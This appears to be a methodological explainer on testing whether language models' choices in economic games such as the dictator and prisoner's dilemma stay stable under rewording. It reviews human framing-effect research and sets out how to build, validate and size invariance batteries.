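# Testing whether language models' social preferences survive rewording and reframing

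## What is a social preference, and what should rewording leave unchanged?

A social preference is a tendency to give weight to other people's payoffs, or to fairness between payoffs, when choosing. Economists measure social preferences in people by watching how they divide money or cooperate in short games with fixed rules. Since about 2023, researchers have given the same games to large language models and used the answers to describe particular models as fair, generous or selfish. These descriptions are accurate only if the answers depend on the payoffs rather than on how they are presented. An invariance battery tests this by giving a model many versions of one decision that differ only in presentation and checking whether its choices stay the same.

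*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on ten neutral wordings of an instruction that gives a model $10 and asks it to divide the money between itself and another participant. Each model received each wording ten times. Most answers were at or near an even split, and Claude 3 Haiku and a DeepSeek model almost always split the money evenly. But the share Gemini 2.0 Flash kept changed sharply with small changes in wording, and also with the unit of money, even between "Bitcoin" and "BTC". People in the same game give away about 28% on average, so all of these answers look generous by comparison. Still, a researcher who used only one wording could have concluded that Gemini was egalitarian or that it was self-sacrificing, depending on the wording.

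### The games

The ten-dollar split is a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection of behavioural tests for AI models, uses $100 and tells the model that the other player "simply receives your choice". A player who cares only about money keeps all of it. Human choices peak at giving nothing and at giving half, which the average doesn't show.

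The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a share, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who expects such a responder offers the minimum. But people typically offer 40 to 50 per cent, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), and they often reject low offers.

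In the trust game, the first player sends some money to the second, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the second player decides how much to send back. The first player profits only if the second returns more than the first sent, and the second is free to keep everything.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Economists write the four payoffs as T > R > P > S, for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff.

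A public goods game creates the same conflict within a group. Each of n players starts with an endowment e and contributes an amount c to a common pool. Every player then receives a fraction m of the pool, where m lies between 1/n and 1. With four players, $10 each and m = 0.5, a dollar in the pool returns 50 cents to the person who contributed it and 50 cents to each of the other three. The players end with $20 each if they all contribute everything, compared with $10 each if nobody contributes.

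### From choices to a utility function

Economists infer preferences from choices because nobody can observe a preference directly. If a player's choices are consistent enough, the player acts as if maximising some utility function, and the choices reveal that function's shape. This "revealed preference" reasoning assumes nothing about what goes on inside the player, so researchers could apply it to software. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) fits such functions to models' offers and states that the models do not want anything. *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023) likewise treats words such as "self-interest" as labels for statistical regularities in the output.

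Some games reveal social preferences more clearly than others. An ultimatum offer of 45% may come from a liking for fairness or from fear of rejection. In a dictator game the recipient cannot reject the offer, so giving money away is better evidence of concern for the recipient. Different motives can still produce the same split, but varying the price of giving can help separate them. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, describe an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller in which delivering a dollar to the recipient cost the dictator between 25 cents and three dollars. About 23% of the dictators behaved as if perfectly selfish, 14% equalised the two payoffs, and another 6% gave only when delivering a dollar cost them less than a dollar, as someone who wanted the largest total payoff would. At a price of exactly one dollar, this last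 group gave nothing, like the selfish dictators, so a single choice at that price could not have distinguished the two groups.

The best-known utility function for such data comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For a player who receives x₁ while the other receives x₂, it reads:

U₁ = x₁ − α · max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β · max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player likes money and dislikes unequal payoffs. The parameter α measures how much the player dislikes earning less than others, and β measures how much the player dislikes earning more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that players dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α), and that β lies between 0 and 1. They exclude β = 1 because a player with that value would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead.

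In the $10 dictator game, a dictator who keeps $7 is $4 ahead of the recipient, so with β = 0.6 the split is worth 7 − 0.6 × 4 = 4.6 to the dictator. The table shows this calculation for three splits and three values of β.

| Kept / given | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $0 | 7.5 | 5 | 4 |
| $7 / $3 | 6 | 5 | 4.6 |
| $5 / $5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The dictator keeps everything if β is below 0.5 and gives half if it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all three splits are equally good for the dictator. The other parameter, α, affects whether a responder in the ultimatum game accepts an offer. An offer of $2 out of $10 leaves the responder $6 behind the proposer, so with α = 1, accepting is worth 2 − 6 = −4. Rejecting is worth 0, so the responder rejects.

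In one study that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60% of dictators gave more than nothing but less than half, which the function as written never predicts. To account for this, Fehr and Schmidt suggest replacing the straight-line penalty for being ahead with a curved one. Rival functions put weight on the total payoff or the worst-off player's payoff instead.

### What the payoffs leave out

The only inputs to all these functions are the amounts of money each person receives. Capraro and colleagues call such preferences outcome-based, and the formula above contains no term for the name of the game, the order of the options or the verb in the instruction. If such a function generates a player's choices, rewording cannot change them.

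In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) separate a game's payoff structure from the rest of the prompt by writing any prompt as a pair (x, z). In an ultimatum game, x holds the stake, the possible offers, the roles and the consequences of accepting or rejecting. z holds everything else, such as whether the proposer is called "Participant 365", "Employee 47" or "Player A". Two prompts with the same x are payoff-equivalent. Action names may also change, provided each new name matches one old action and leads to the same payoffs. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) include this one-to-one relabelling in their definition in *Same Game, Different Story*.

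*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how similar a reworded game and a different game can look. Two of its prompts describe the same game, and both ask for a whole number x out of $100. The first calls x the "allocation" for the other player, and the second calls it the payment that the other player receives. Another prompt looks almost the same, but it is a different game because the other player receives only $0.25x.

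Changes of amount are easy to misclassify. A split of $1,000 is not a reworded split of $10, and Einwiller and colleagues concede that their changes of amount and unit do not leave the task exactly the same. However, multiplying every payoff by ten does not change how the Fehr-Schmidt function ranks the options. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, therefore treat a rescaled game as the same game in other units, provided that the agent cares only about the stated payoffs and the form of the numbers does not matter.

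In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) call this requirement the principle of invariance, meaning that preference between options should not depend on how they are described. A language model usually draws each piece of its answer at random from a set of weighted candidates, so the same prompt sent twice can produce two different splits. Invariance for a language model should therefore apply to the whole distribution of choices. Let π(x, z) be the probabilities with which a model picks each action when payoffs x are presented as z. With the sampling settings fixed, invariance requires π(x, z) = π(x, z′) for any two presentations z and z′ of the same payoffs.

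Testing whether a preference survives rewording requires comparing the distribution of a model's choices, not just the average. A model that always gives $5 has the same mean as one that gives $0 half the time and $10 the other half, but few people would call them equally fair. The comparison also needs more than a handful of replies per wording. If a model cooperates with probability one half, ten replies will split seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time, even when the wording stays the same.

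Dong and colleagues argue that models should be invariant to rewording because users delegate decisions to them. Suppose a user cares only about x, and exactly one distribution over actions serves that user best. A model that behaves differently under two wordings of the same x must then serve the user less well than it could under at least one of them. This argument depends largely on there being only one best distribution. The dictator with β = 0.5 could let the wording determine the split and lose nothing. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, that preferences are often incomplete. Somebody may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without any exact price at which they would switch from buying to refusing, and inside that range a choice that follows the wording is no error. But if a model has no settled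 ranking between giving $40 and giving $50, researchers cannot report a precise level of generosity for it either.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but wrong. Sending one prompt a hundred times tests reliability only for that wording. A broader test uses prompts that differ in wording or framing but have the same payoffs, much as a school might set two versions of an exam to see whether pupils get the same marks.

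Invariance tests are mostly informative about validity when a model fails them. If changing a label changes the split, the split doesn't depend on payoffs alone, which undermines the claim to have measured an outcome-based preference. Passing is much weaker evidence. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues call their own score a reliability statistic and point out that a model can be invariant because it ignores the game entirely. A model can also be invariant because it is repeating what it has learned about the game. Cook and colleagues found that models justified their offers by citing research on the same games, which makes the offers look more like recalled knowledge than a player's own choices.

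The $0.25 prompt can detect such a model. Giving x out of $100 now leaves the dictator with 100 − x and the recipient with a quarter of x. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, a dictator with β = 0.6, who gave half before, should now give nothing because reducing inequality costs too much. One with β = 0.9 should give $80, which leaves both with $20. Only a dictator with β of exactly 0.8 would be willing to keep giving $50. A model that answers "50" to both prompts could pass any number of paraphrase tests without showing that anyone's payoff affects its choices, though a curved penalty for inequality could justify that answer for some players. Tests should therefore measure payoff sensitivity, meaning how much choices change when the consequences change, as well as invariance.

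### Surface changes and meaning-bearing changes

So far z has included everything that is not a payoff, but these things are not all alike. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish logically equivalent descriptions from information equivalent ones. "85% survive" and "15% die" are logically equivalent because each entails the other, but they may not be information equivalent, because a speaker's choice between them can tell a listener something relevant. A listener who responds to that hint is not being irrational.

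A game's name can also give players information. Fehr and Schmidt note that naming a one-shot prisoner's dilemma the "Community Game" instead of the "Wall Street Game" leads people to contribute more. They find this compatible with their model because the friendlier name may lead players to expect fairer partners, without changing the weight they put on each other's payoffs. They also think a person's aversion to inequality probably differs between personal matters with a friend and business with a stranger, in which case the relationship changes the preference itself.

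A surface change, such as a paraphrase, a new order of options, or arbitrary action labels like J and K, is meant to carry no information. A meaning-bearing change, such as a moral word, a relationship or an assigned persona, may tell the player something even though the stated payoffs stay the same. If a model's choice shifts under a surface change, that is direct evidence against reading the choice as a preference over payoffs. Shifts under a meaning-bearing change need interpreting first, and Capraro and colleagues would take some of them as evidence of a different kind of preference, one over how people describe actions as well as over the actions' outcomes.

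The line between relevant and irrelevant changes in wording is not sharp. "Employee 47" is on Dong and colleagues' list of irrelevant labels, but it suggests a workplace. A harder case comes from Cook and colleagues, who described a dictator game between Player A and Player B to each model, and asked it in some prompts to advise Player A and in others to be Player A. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering almost nothing when it was the adviser, but offered more than two fifths of the pot when it was the player. The payoffs were the same in both roles, but an adviser may reasonably take the job to be getting the most money for the client, so the gap need not show an unstable preference.

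## How far do people's own choices survive rewording?

People's choices often change with rewording too. In social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, changing only the name of the game can change how many people cooperate. Choices in the dictator game are usually more stable, unless the new wording is morally loaded. These results are a human benchmark for models, though whether a model should meet the same standard is a separate question.

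### The name of the game

In the best-known of these experiments, *The name of the game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), Stanford undergraduates and Israeli fighter pilots played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Half of each group played it as the "Wall Street Game" and half as the "Community Game", with the same payoffs. More players cooperated in the Community Game. People who tried to predict the players' moves greatly underestimated the effect of the name. The players' reputations did not distinguish those who cooperated from those who defected.

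Fehr and Schmidt explained the friendlier name's effect as a change in players' beliefs about their partners. But the name could also change players' preferences, so that they care more about what their partners get.

A change in beliefs alone can be enough to change a player's choice. Suppose a player in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and nothing, has the Fehr-Schmidt function with α = β = 0.6. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to this player and defecting is worth 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth −3 and defecting is worth 1. The player therefore wants to do whatever the partner does. If the player believes the partner will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 6p − 3 on average and defecting is worth 1 + p, so the player cooperates only if p is above 0.8. A name that raises p from 0.7 to 0.9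 switches this player from defecting to cooperating without any change in α or β.

Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, tested whether a game's name changes how much people care about their partners or what they expect their partners to do. Players who chose at the same time again cooperated more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game". The difference vanished when the players moved in turn, and also when only one of them controlled her own action. A second mover already knows what the first has done, so the name can't change her beliefs about it. If the name had made people care more about their partners, second movers should still have cooperated more in the Community Game. First movers are a less clear test, because they still have to guess how the second mover will respond.

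Later experiments mostly show that beliefs matter, but the effect of the game's name is less consistent. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports that, in a repeated game with sequential moves, people contributed more under the Wall Street name than under the Community name, the reverse of the classic result. The difference disappeared after controlling for players' beliefs about each other. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* measured social preferences and beliefs in a series of public goods games. Both predicted how much people contributed, but the results on framing were mixed.

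### Games in which only one person acts

The dictator game offers a simpler way to separate beliefs from preferences. The recipient does nothing, so the dictator has no move to predict. If a new wording still changes the split, it has probably changed what the dictator wants to do.

The dictator game rules out beliefs about what the other player will do, but a dictator's beliefs about what the recipient expects can still matter. Dictators may feel guilty about giving less than they think the recipient expects, and rewording the game could change what they think. Capraro, Halpern and Perc's review of language and preferences gives the example of a traveller whose guilt at not tipping a taxi driver depends on what she thinks the driver expects.

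Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues ran three dictator-game experiments in 2013, in a laboratory and online. They described the decision as giving in some versions and as taking or keeping in others, and in one experiment they also replaced "give" and "keep" with "transfer". *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) lists the study as finding no significant framing effect. The study had 479 participants by Flage's count, making it the largest in that list to compare giving with taking.

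Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, compared the two games among 298 people in Cologne. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player started with 100 Talers, an experimental currency. In one version, players chose how much of their own money to transfer to their partner, and the experimenters doubled that amount. In the other, players chose how much of their partner's money to transfer to themselves, and the experimenters doubled whatever the players left. Every pair of choices in one version had a counterpart in the other with the same payoffs, and neither version used the words "give" or "take".

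Cooperation was more than twice as high in the first version. Players also expected more cooperation in that version, which fits the beliefs explanation. But Goerg and colleagues caution that people who cooperate may assume that others are like them. In a matching dictator game, neither transfers nor expectations differed significantly between the two versions.

That null result is weak evidence, because only 48 dictators saw each version. Flage pooled 39 experiments, with 7,262 decisions, and found that recipients ended up with 35.5% of the money when it started in their hands (the taking version), compared with 27.5% when it started in the dictator's. An experiment with 48 dictators per version has only about a one in four chance of detecting a gap of that size; a reliable test needs more than 200 per version. Of the individual studies Flage lists, 14 found more generosity in the taking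 version, 3 less and 16 no significant difference. Flage also checked for selective publication and found no sign that it had produced the pooled result.

Moving the money into the recipient's hands suggests whose money it is, so it does more than reword the game. Even standard instructions can differ in what they suggest about ownership. *Mine, Ours or Yours?* compared three sets in a classroom dictator game. Students whose instructions presented the task as dividing money gave away 52% on average, while those who saw it as a test of generosity gave away 35%.

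### When the words are moral

In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) had dictators choose between taking $0.50 and leaving the other person nothing, or the reverse. Because the choice was all-or-nothing, they could write six versions of the instructions that differed only in the verb. The options were "steal" and "don't steal" in one version, for example, and "boost" and "don't boost" in another. After removing duplicate entries and anyone who failed a comprehension question, they had 567 Americans, each of whom saw one version.

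| Verb in the instructions | Dictators who let the other person have the $0.50 |
|---|---|
| Steal | 29.5% |
| Take | 15% |
| Demand | 15% |
| Donate | 12% |
| Give | 9% |
| Boost | 5.0% |

The rates for the middle four verbs are calculated from the regression coefficients that Capraro and Vanzo report. Those four do not differ significantly from one another, so much of the effect comes from "steal", which produced more generosity than any other verb. Capraro and Vanzo also reversed the order of the two options for half the participants, and this surface change made no significant difference.

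They then asked 221 other people to rate how right or wrong each action sounded, from −1 to 1. For each verb, they subtracted the rating of the selfish option from the rating of the generous one. Dictators in the first study were generous more often when this gap was wider. The odds of a generous choice roughly tripled when the gap widened by half a point. This is a small test, with only six verbs, but the raters had made no choice of their own to justify.

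These results are compatible with the null results from Cologne. Goerg and colleagues point out that their instructions were deliberately neutral, whereas "steal" and "donate" imply a moral judgement. The word "steal" can put a dictator off even if the dictator makes no prediction about how others will behave.

### Do people have preferences over language?

The payoffs are the same in every row of the table, so no utility function that depends only on payoffs can produce those differences. Capraro and colleagues conclude in their review that utility depends on the language describing an action as well as on its outcomes. They cite similar results from other games. In the ultimatum game, responders turn down offers more often when the instructions call this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they call it "reducing the proposer's payoff". In another game, people choose between an equal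 division and an unequal one with a larger total. They tend to choose the equal division when the labels are "more fair" and "less fair", and the larger total when the labels are "more generous" and "less generous".

One utility function in the review, which Capraro and Perc introduced in earlier work, shows how a word can enter the calculation:

u(a) = v(π(a)) + μ · P(a)

Here π(a) is the money the player gets from action a, v is the value of that money to the player, P(a) is how right the player thinks the action is, and μ is the weight the player puts on doing right. Suppose a dictator values money at face value and has a μ of 40 cents per point of rightness. If "don't steal" seems 1.5 points more right than "steal", being generous has a moral value of 60 cents, which is more than the 50 cents it costs. If "boost" seems only 0.8 points more right than "don't boost", being generous has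 a moral value of 32 cents, so the dictator keeps the money.

Capraro and colleagues propose a broader account of language-based preferences, in which people can attach utility to any feature of a description, moral or not. They point to experienced physicians, who judge a treatment differently depending on whether they see its survival rate or its death rate.

This generality is also the proposal's main weakness. A function that can assign a different utility to every description will fit any set of choices after the fact, so no experiment can count against it. To make the proposal testable, researchers have to specify in advance which words will change which choices. Capraro and Vanzo's moral ratings do that, but they also make the preference over language look unnecessary. If "steal" matters only because it makes keeping the money seem more wrong, the dictator may have stable preferences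 for money and for doing the right thing, and the word has changed only which action seems right.

An experiment by John List, which the review also covers, supports this simpler reading. List gave dictators $10 and recipients $5, and let the dictators give away up to $5. About 70% gave something. When List added the option of taking $1 from the recipient, giving nothing became the most common choice, although only 20% took the dollar. List changed the available options but not the name for giving. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber found that people consider giving nothing far more appropriate when taking is possible. Language-based models can also fit List's result, but a concern for what is appropriate explains both his result and the effect of "steal".

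In *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024) tried to answer the objection by measuring the language directly. They collected 61 sets of dictator-game instructions from 12 articles and had GPT-4 estimate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how positively people would rate keeping everything, giving half and giving everything. Across studies, people gave more when the wording made the generous options sound better by comparison (pooled coefficient 0.08, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.13).

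The evidence is suggestive at best. GPT-4 may have seen some of these published experiments in training, in which case its ratings are not independent of the results. The ratings also fit poorly with the experiments by Dreber and her colleagues. GPT-4 rated giving half at 5.40 in one version framed as giving and at 2.50 in the matching version framed as taking, yet dictators behaved almost the same in both.

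### How large the effects are

Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual answers. Flage's pooled estimate for taking versus giving is a fairly small d of 0.26. The eight-point gap is the difference in the average amount left to the recipient, and the spread among individual dictators is about 30 points. In a study with equal numbers of dictators in each version, a d of 0.26 means the version accounts for less than 2% of the variation in what they leave. The choice among Capraro and Vanzo's six verbs accounts for about 5%.

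These averages combine experiments with very different results. Flage attributes about 70% of the variation between studies to real differences in the effect rather than to chance, and finds a larger effect when dictators have earned the money or when the recipient is a charity. Moral judgements outside economic games appear to be more sensitive to wording. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, which pools 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, found an average d of 0.50 when different people saw each wording. It also found some evidence of publication bias.

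All these figures compare one wording with another, even when one of them is neutral. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* argues that people given only the rules of a game think of a real-life situation themselves, and that this situation varies from person to person. Goerg and colleagues cite an experiment in which people given a neutral prisoner's dilemma behaved like those given a cooperative version of it. A gap between a neutral wording and a loaded one may therefore understate how much presentation matters.

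Most of the experiments also show each person only one wording, because seeing "steal" first might change how someone answers "boost". These experiments can measure how far the average moves, but not how many people would choose differently. The gap between "steal" and "boost" implies that at least a quarter of dictators would choose differently under the other verb. The eight-point gap in Flage's data could come from everybody leaving slightly more or from a few people leaving much more. With a language model, researchers can send every wording to the same model in separate conversations, so that no answer influences the next.

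## How is an invariance battery built?

An invariance battery starts from one game with fixed payoffs. Researchers choose which parts of the prompt to vary, write the variants, and check that each still describes the same game. They send every variant to the model many times, record the choice in each reply, and compare the choices across variants. A mistake at any of these steps can make the model's preferences look more or less stable than they are.

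### Fixing the payoffs and choosing what to vary

Researchers first write the game down without any story, listing the players, the actions open to each, and the payoffs for every combination of actions. They can then check each variant against this description. They usually need more than one set of payoffs to measure payoff sensitivity as well. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which compares reasoning models with people, uses several equivalent wordings of the dictator game at each stake.

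The next step is to list presentation factors, such as the phrasing of the rules, the order of the options and the names of the actions. Each factor should be able to change on its own. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) does this in a four-player game, with separate variants for the wording, the strength of the players' assigned identities, the emphasis on incentives and the labels. If one variant changed both the wording and the identity, it would be unclear which had affected the choices.

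Other parts of the prompt should stay the same. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) requires all variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Requesting a bare number in one variant and step-by-step reasoning in another would change more than the wording.

Even a short phrase can carry information. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six copies of a model played a group game over ten rounds. Each player started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool each round. If the pool fell short of 120 units, everyone would lose their remaining savings with probability p. The standard prompt hinted twice at an equal split, which comes to 20 units each. Deleting the hints changed no payoffs, but Qwen3-235B's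 average contribution rose from 18.4 units to 34.7. A battery that classed this deletion as a surface change would exaggerate how much the model reacts to phrasing alone.

A battery can detect sensitivity only to the factors it varies. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a case in which a finding was real but its explanation was wrong. The researchers added the variant that exposed the error only after reading the transcripts. Reading some replies before finalizing the set of variants may reveal missing ones earlier.

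### Writing the variants

Einwiller and colleagues wrote their ten dictator-game instructions by hand. They distrust model-written variants because a model generates them by random sampling, which makes their neutrality uncertain. Writing by hand gives control over every word, but it is slow, and a few people's paraphrases may resemble one another or share a slant that none of the writers noticed.

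A model can easily write hundreds of paraphrases, but some will drift in meaning. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) instructs its paraphrasing model to preserve every constraint, number and entity, but still needs a second stage to filter out rewrites whose meaning has shifted. In an economic game, the drift may come from changing a single word, such as "send" to "share", which suggests what a decent person would do.

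Generated stories change the most. Dong and colleagues used ChatGPT to write most of their alternative settings, and the stories sometimes add a relationship between the players. In their plain ultimatum game, the other player is an anonymous participant, but in the stories it is a collaborator who was also involved in the work and might therefore deserve a share. Because every ultimatum story has this collaborator, comparing two stories is fairer than comparing a story with the plain version. The stories still differ in other ways that could matter. In the dictator game, for example, one dictator receives a performance bonus, which sounds earned, while another has funds left over from a project. Stories are closer to the situations in which people use models, but they usually make meaning-bearing changes.

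### Checking that a rewrite means the same

A similarity score is a poor test of whether two prompts describe the same game. The dictator-game prompt that pays the recipient only $0.25x would probably pass it. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.93 between variants of a prompt, where 1 means identical, but the study also asked three people whether each pair of prompts required the same task. Another method, used in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), is to test entailment in both directions. The original and the rewrite must each imply the other, so a rewrite that drops a rule should fail. That study also uses different models to write the paraphrases and to check them.

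The most fully documented recent paraphrase check comes from outside economic games. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProtectionBench, a set of 285 prompts about protection dilemmas. In one, an e-book reader falls into five centimetres of clean water where a healthy Labrador is standing, and the model must say which it would deal with first. The dog is in little danger, but the water could ruin the device. Nobody divides money and there is no second player, so the answers do not measure a social preference in the sense used here. But the method for checking paraphrases would work equally well for a dictator game.

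Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each prompt once, with instructions to keep the facts, the numbers and the order of the two options, and to add no hazards or moral rules. GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash then independently judged whether each rewrite had the same meaning as the original, kept its constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. The last criterion matters because near-copies would make any model look stable. Li and colleagues dropped a rewrite if either judge rejected it on any criterion, which left 262. They also read 50 rewrites and found no changes of meaning. If those 50 were a random sample, up to about one in twenty of the accepted rewrites could still have a changed meaning.

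Four models answered each accepted rewrite four times. The table shows how often they put the person or animal first under the original wording, and how many percentage points that rate changed with the rewrites.

| Model | Original wording | Change after rewording | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | −3.0 | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | +2.1 | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | −1.0 | −5.6 to +3.8 |
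| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | −5.6 | −22.3 to +9.8 |

Every interval includes zero, so Li and colleagues detected no reliable shift, but this doesn't show that there was none. To claim stability, researchers should decide in advance how large a shift they would ignore, then check that the whole interval fits within that margin. With a margin of ten points either way, the first three models would pass and Jev would not, while no model would pass with a margin of five points.

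The averages could also hide changes that cancel out. GLM put the person or animal first at least once on 40% of prompts both before and after rewording, but these may not be the same prompts. GLM was also one of the two judges, so it helped choose the rewrites it was then tested on. For the three models that answered in free text, different AI judges classified the original and the reworded answers, so differences between the judges could create an apparent shift or hide a real one.

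The check also covered only one kind of change. Each prompt had a single rewrite, and the options stayed in the same order. The check did not include the three models that most often gave both answers to the same unchanged prompt (MiniMax M3, dots3-note-prev and Qwen3.5-27B). Li and colleagues claim robustness only to the rewrites they tested, which is about as much as the data support.

### Combining the factors

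The simplest design changes one factor at a time. Einwiller and colleagues tried eight system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), eight amounts and eight units, keeping the other two factors at their defaults each time. This shows the effect of each factor on its own, but not whether factors interact. For example, a model might favour the first option only when the options are called A and B.

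A full factorial design tests every combination of the factors being varied. Suppose a battery has five factors with two versions each: the phrasing, the order of the options, the action labels, the position of the payoff table and the title. That makes 2⁵ = 32 prompts. If a researcher runs each prompt with three sets of payoffs and collects 50 replies for each set, the battery needs 4,800 replies per model.

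A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset of the possible combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used one to study five changes to the training of small language models, and the same arithmetic applies to prompts. Five prompt factors with two versions each give 32 combinations. Researchers can code the two versions of each factor as −1 and +1 and keep only the 16 combinations whose five codes multiply to +1. Each version of a factor appears in eight of those 16, and each pairing of two factors' versions appears in four, so researchers can still separate the effect of every factor and of every pair.

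The saving makes some results ambiguous. In this design, the effect of option order cannot be separated from any joint effect of the other four factors, and the joint effect of two factors cannot be separated from that of the remaining three. Researchers usually assume that interactions among three or more factors are small. If they are not, two large effects with opposite signs could cancel and look like no effect.

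A first screening can use a much smaller fraction of the possible combinations. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 optional prompt instructions by testing 21 of the 455 possible sets of three on maths problems. Messing recommends a small pilot to find out which factors matter before paying for a large design. In a safety benchmark that Messing analysed, using three prompts and three AI judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A full factorial design with repeats cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5%.

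Counterbalancing deals with features that every prompt must have in some form. One option has to come first, so researchers put cooperation first in half the prompts and second in the other half. They also make J mean "cooperate" in half the prompts and "defect" in the other half, and vary the labels independently of the order. Li and colleagues counterbalanced both the labels and the order across the four requests to Jev, which returns a choice between two labelled options instead of free text.

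Counterbalancing the order of the options keeps a model's bias toward the first option from shifting the average cooperation rate, but it doesn't remove the bias. A model that always picks the first option will cooperate in exactly half of a counterbalanced set, so it will seem to favor neither cooperation nor defection. Researchers therefore also need to report the results for each order separately.

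### Does the model understand the game, and do the payoffs matter?

A paraphrase that makes the rules harder to follow may change a model's choices by confusing it. Comprehension questions can reveal this confusion. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) asked models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma about the rules, the past moves and the current totals. For example, it asked for the lowest possible payoff in a round and what a player did in round five. Each wording needs its own check, preferably in a separate conversation so that the questions do not influence play.

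A correct answer shows only that the model can state the fact when asked. Huynh and colleagues asked their models which paid more on average, contributing a fair share and reaching the target or contributing nothing and missing it. Three of the five models mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk of catastrophe rose, but their contributions hardly changed. An extremely cautious player might also behave this way, so the result does not prove that the models ignored the risk.

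Positive controls test payoff sensitivity by changing the consequences enough that a player who cares about them should choose differently. In Huynh and colleagues' game, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 20.0 units on average under the standard prompt and under each of two rewordings. It also contributed 20.0 units when the risk was zero and a contribution protected nobody, which paraphrases alone would not have revealed. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 19.8 or 19.9 units under the standard prompt and the rewordings, but nothing at zero risk.

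A failed control still needs interpretation, because the prompt's wording may have caused the failure. Gemini could respond to zero risk, but it did not do so under the standard prompt, which said that the group "must" reach its target and gave the player no goal. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and added that only the player's own cash mattered, Gemini's zero-risk contribution fell to 1.4 units. With neutral wording alone, it was 19.9.

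*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) shows the pattern that a good battery tests for. Models played a prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar the other player was to them. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor did not qualitatively change their choices. But when cooperating benefited the other player more, at the same cost to the cooperator, models started cooperating at lower levels of similarity.

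A control is informative only if its correct answer differs from the one the model would have given anyway. In one of Li and colleagues' controls, a cat falls from a high balcony towards stone while a cup falls towards a padded box. Jev put the endangered person or animal first every time, but it usually did that in the main test as well. Another control, which replaces the person or animal with a sturdy object such as a rubber ball, is more revealing for Jev. Jev chose the fragile object every time, so it was not simply choosing the less vulnerable side. Each control had only ten prompts, which is enough to detect a crude rule but not an occasional error.

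### How many prompts, and how many replies?

Extra replies to one prompt cannot stand in for extra wordings. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives a formula for right and wrong answers on a benchmark that applies equally to cooperating and defecting. Suppose there are n wordings with k replies each, and every wording has its own cooperation rate. If those rates have mean μ and standard deviation σ across all the wordings a researcher might have used, the variance of the measured average is

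(μ − μ² − σ²) / nk + σ² / n

The first term is sampling noise, which shrinks as the total number of replies grows. The second comes from the choice of wordings, and only more wordings can shrink it. The table shows three ways to allocate 100 replies for a model that cooperates half the time on average (μ = 0.5), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between wordings (σ = 0.2).

| Wordings | Replies per wording | Standard error of the average |
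|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20.5 points |
| 10 | 10 | 7.8 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points |

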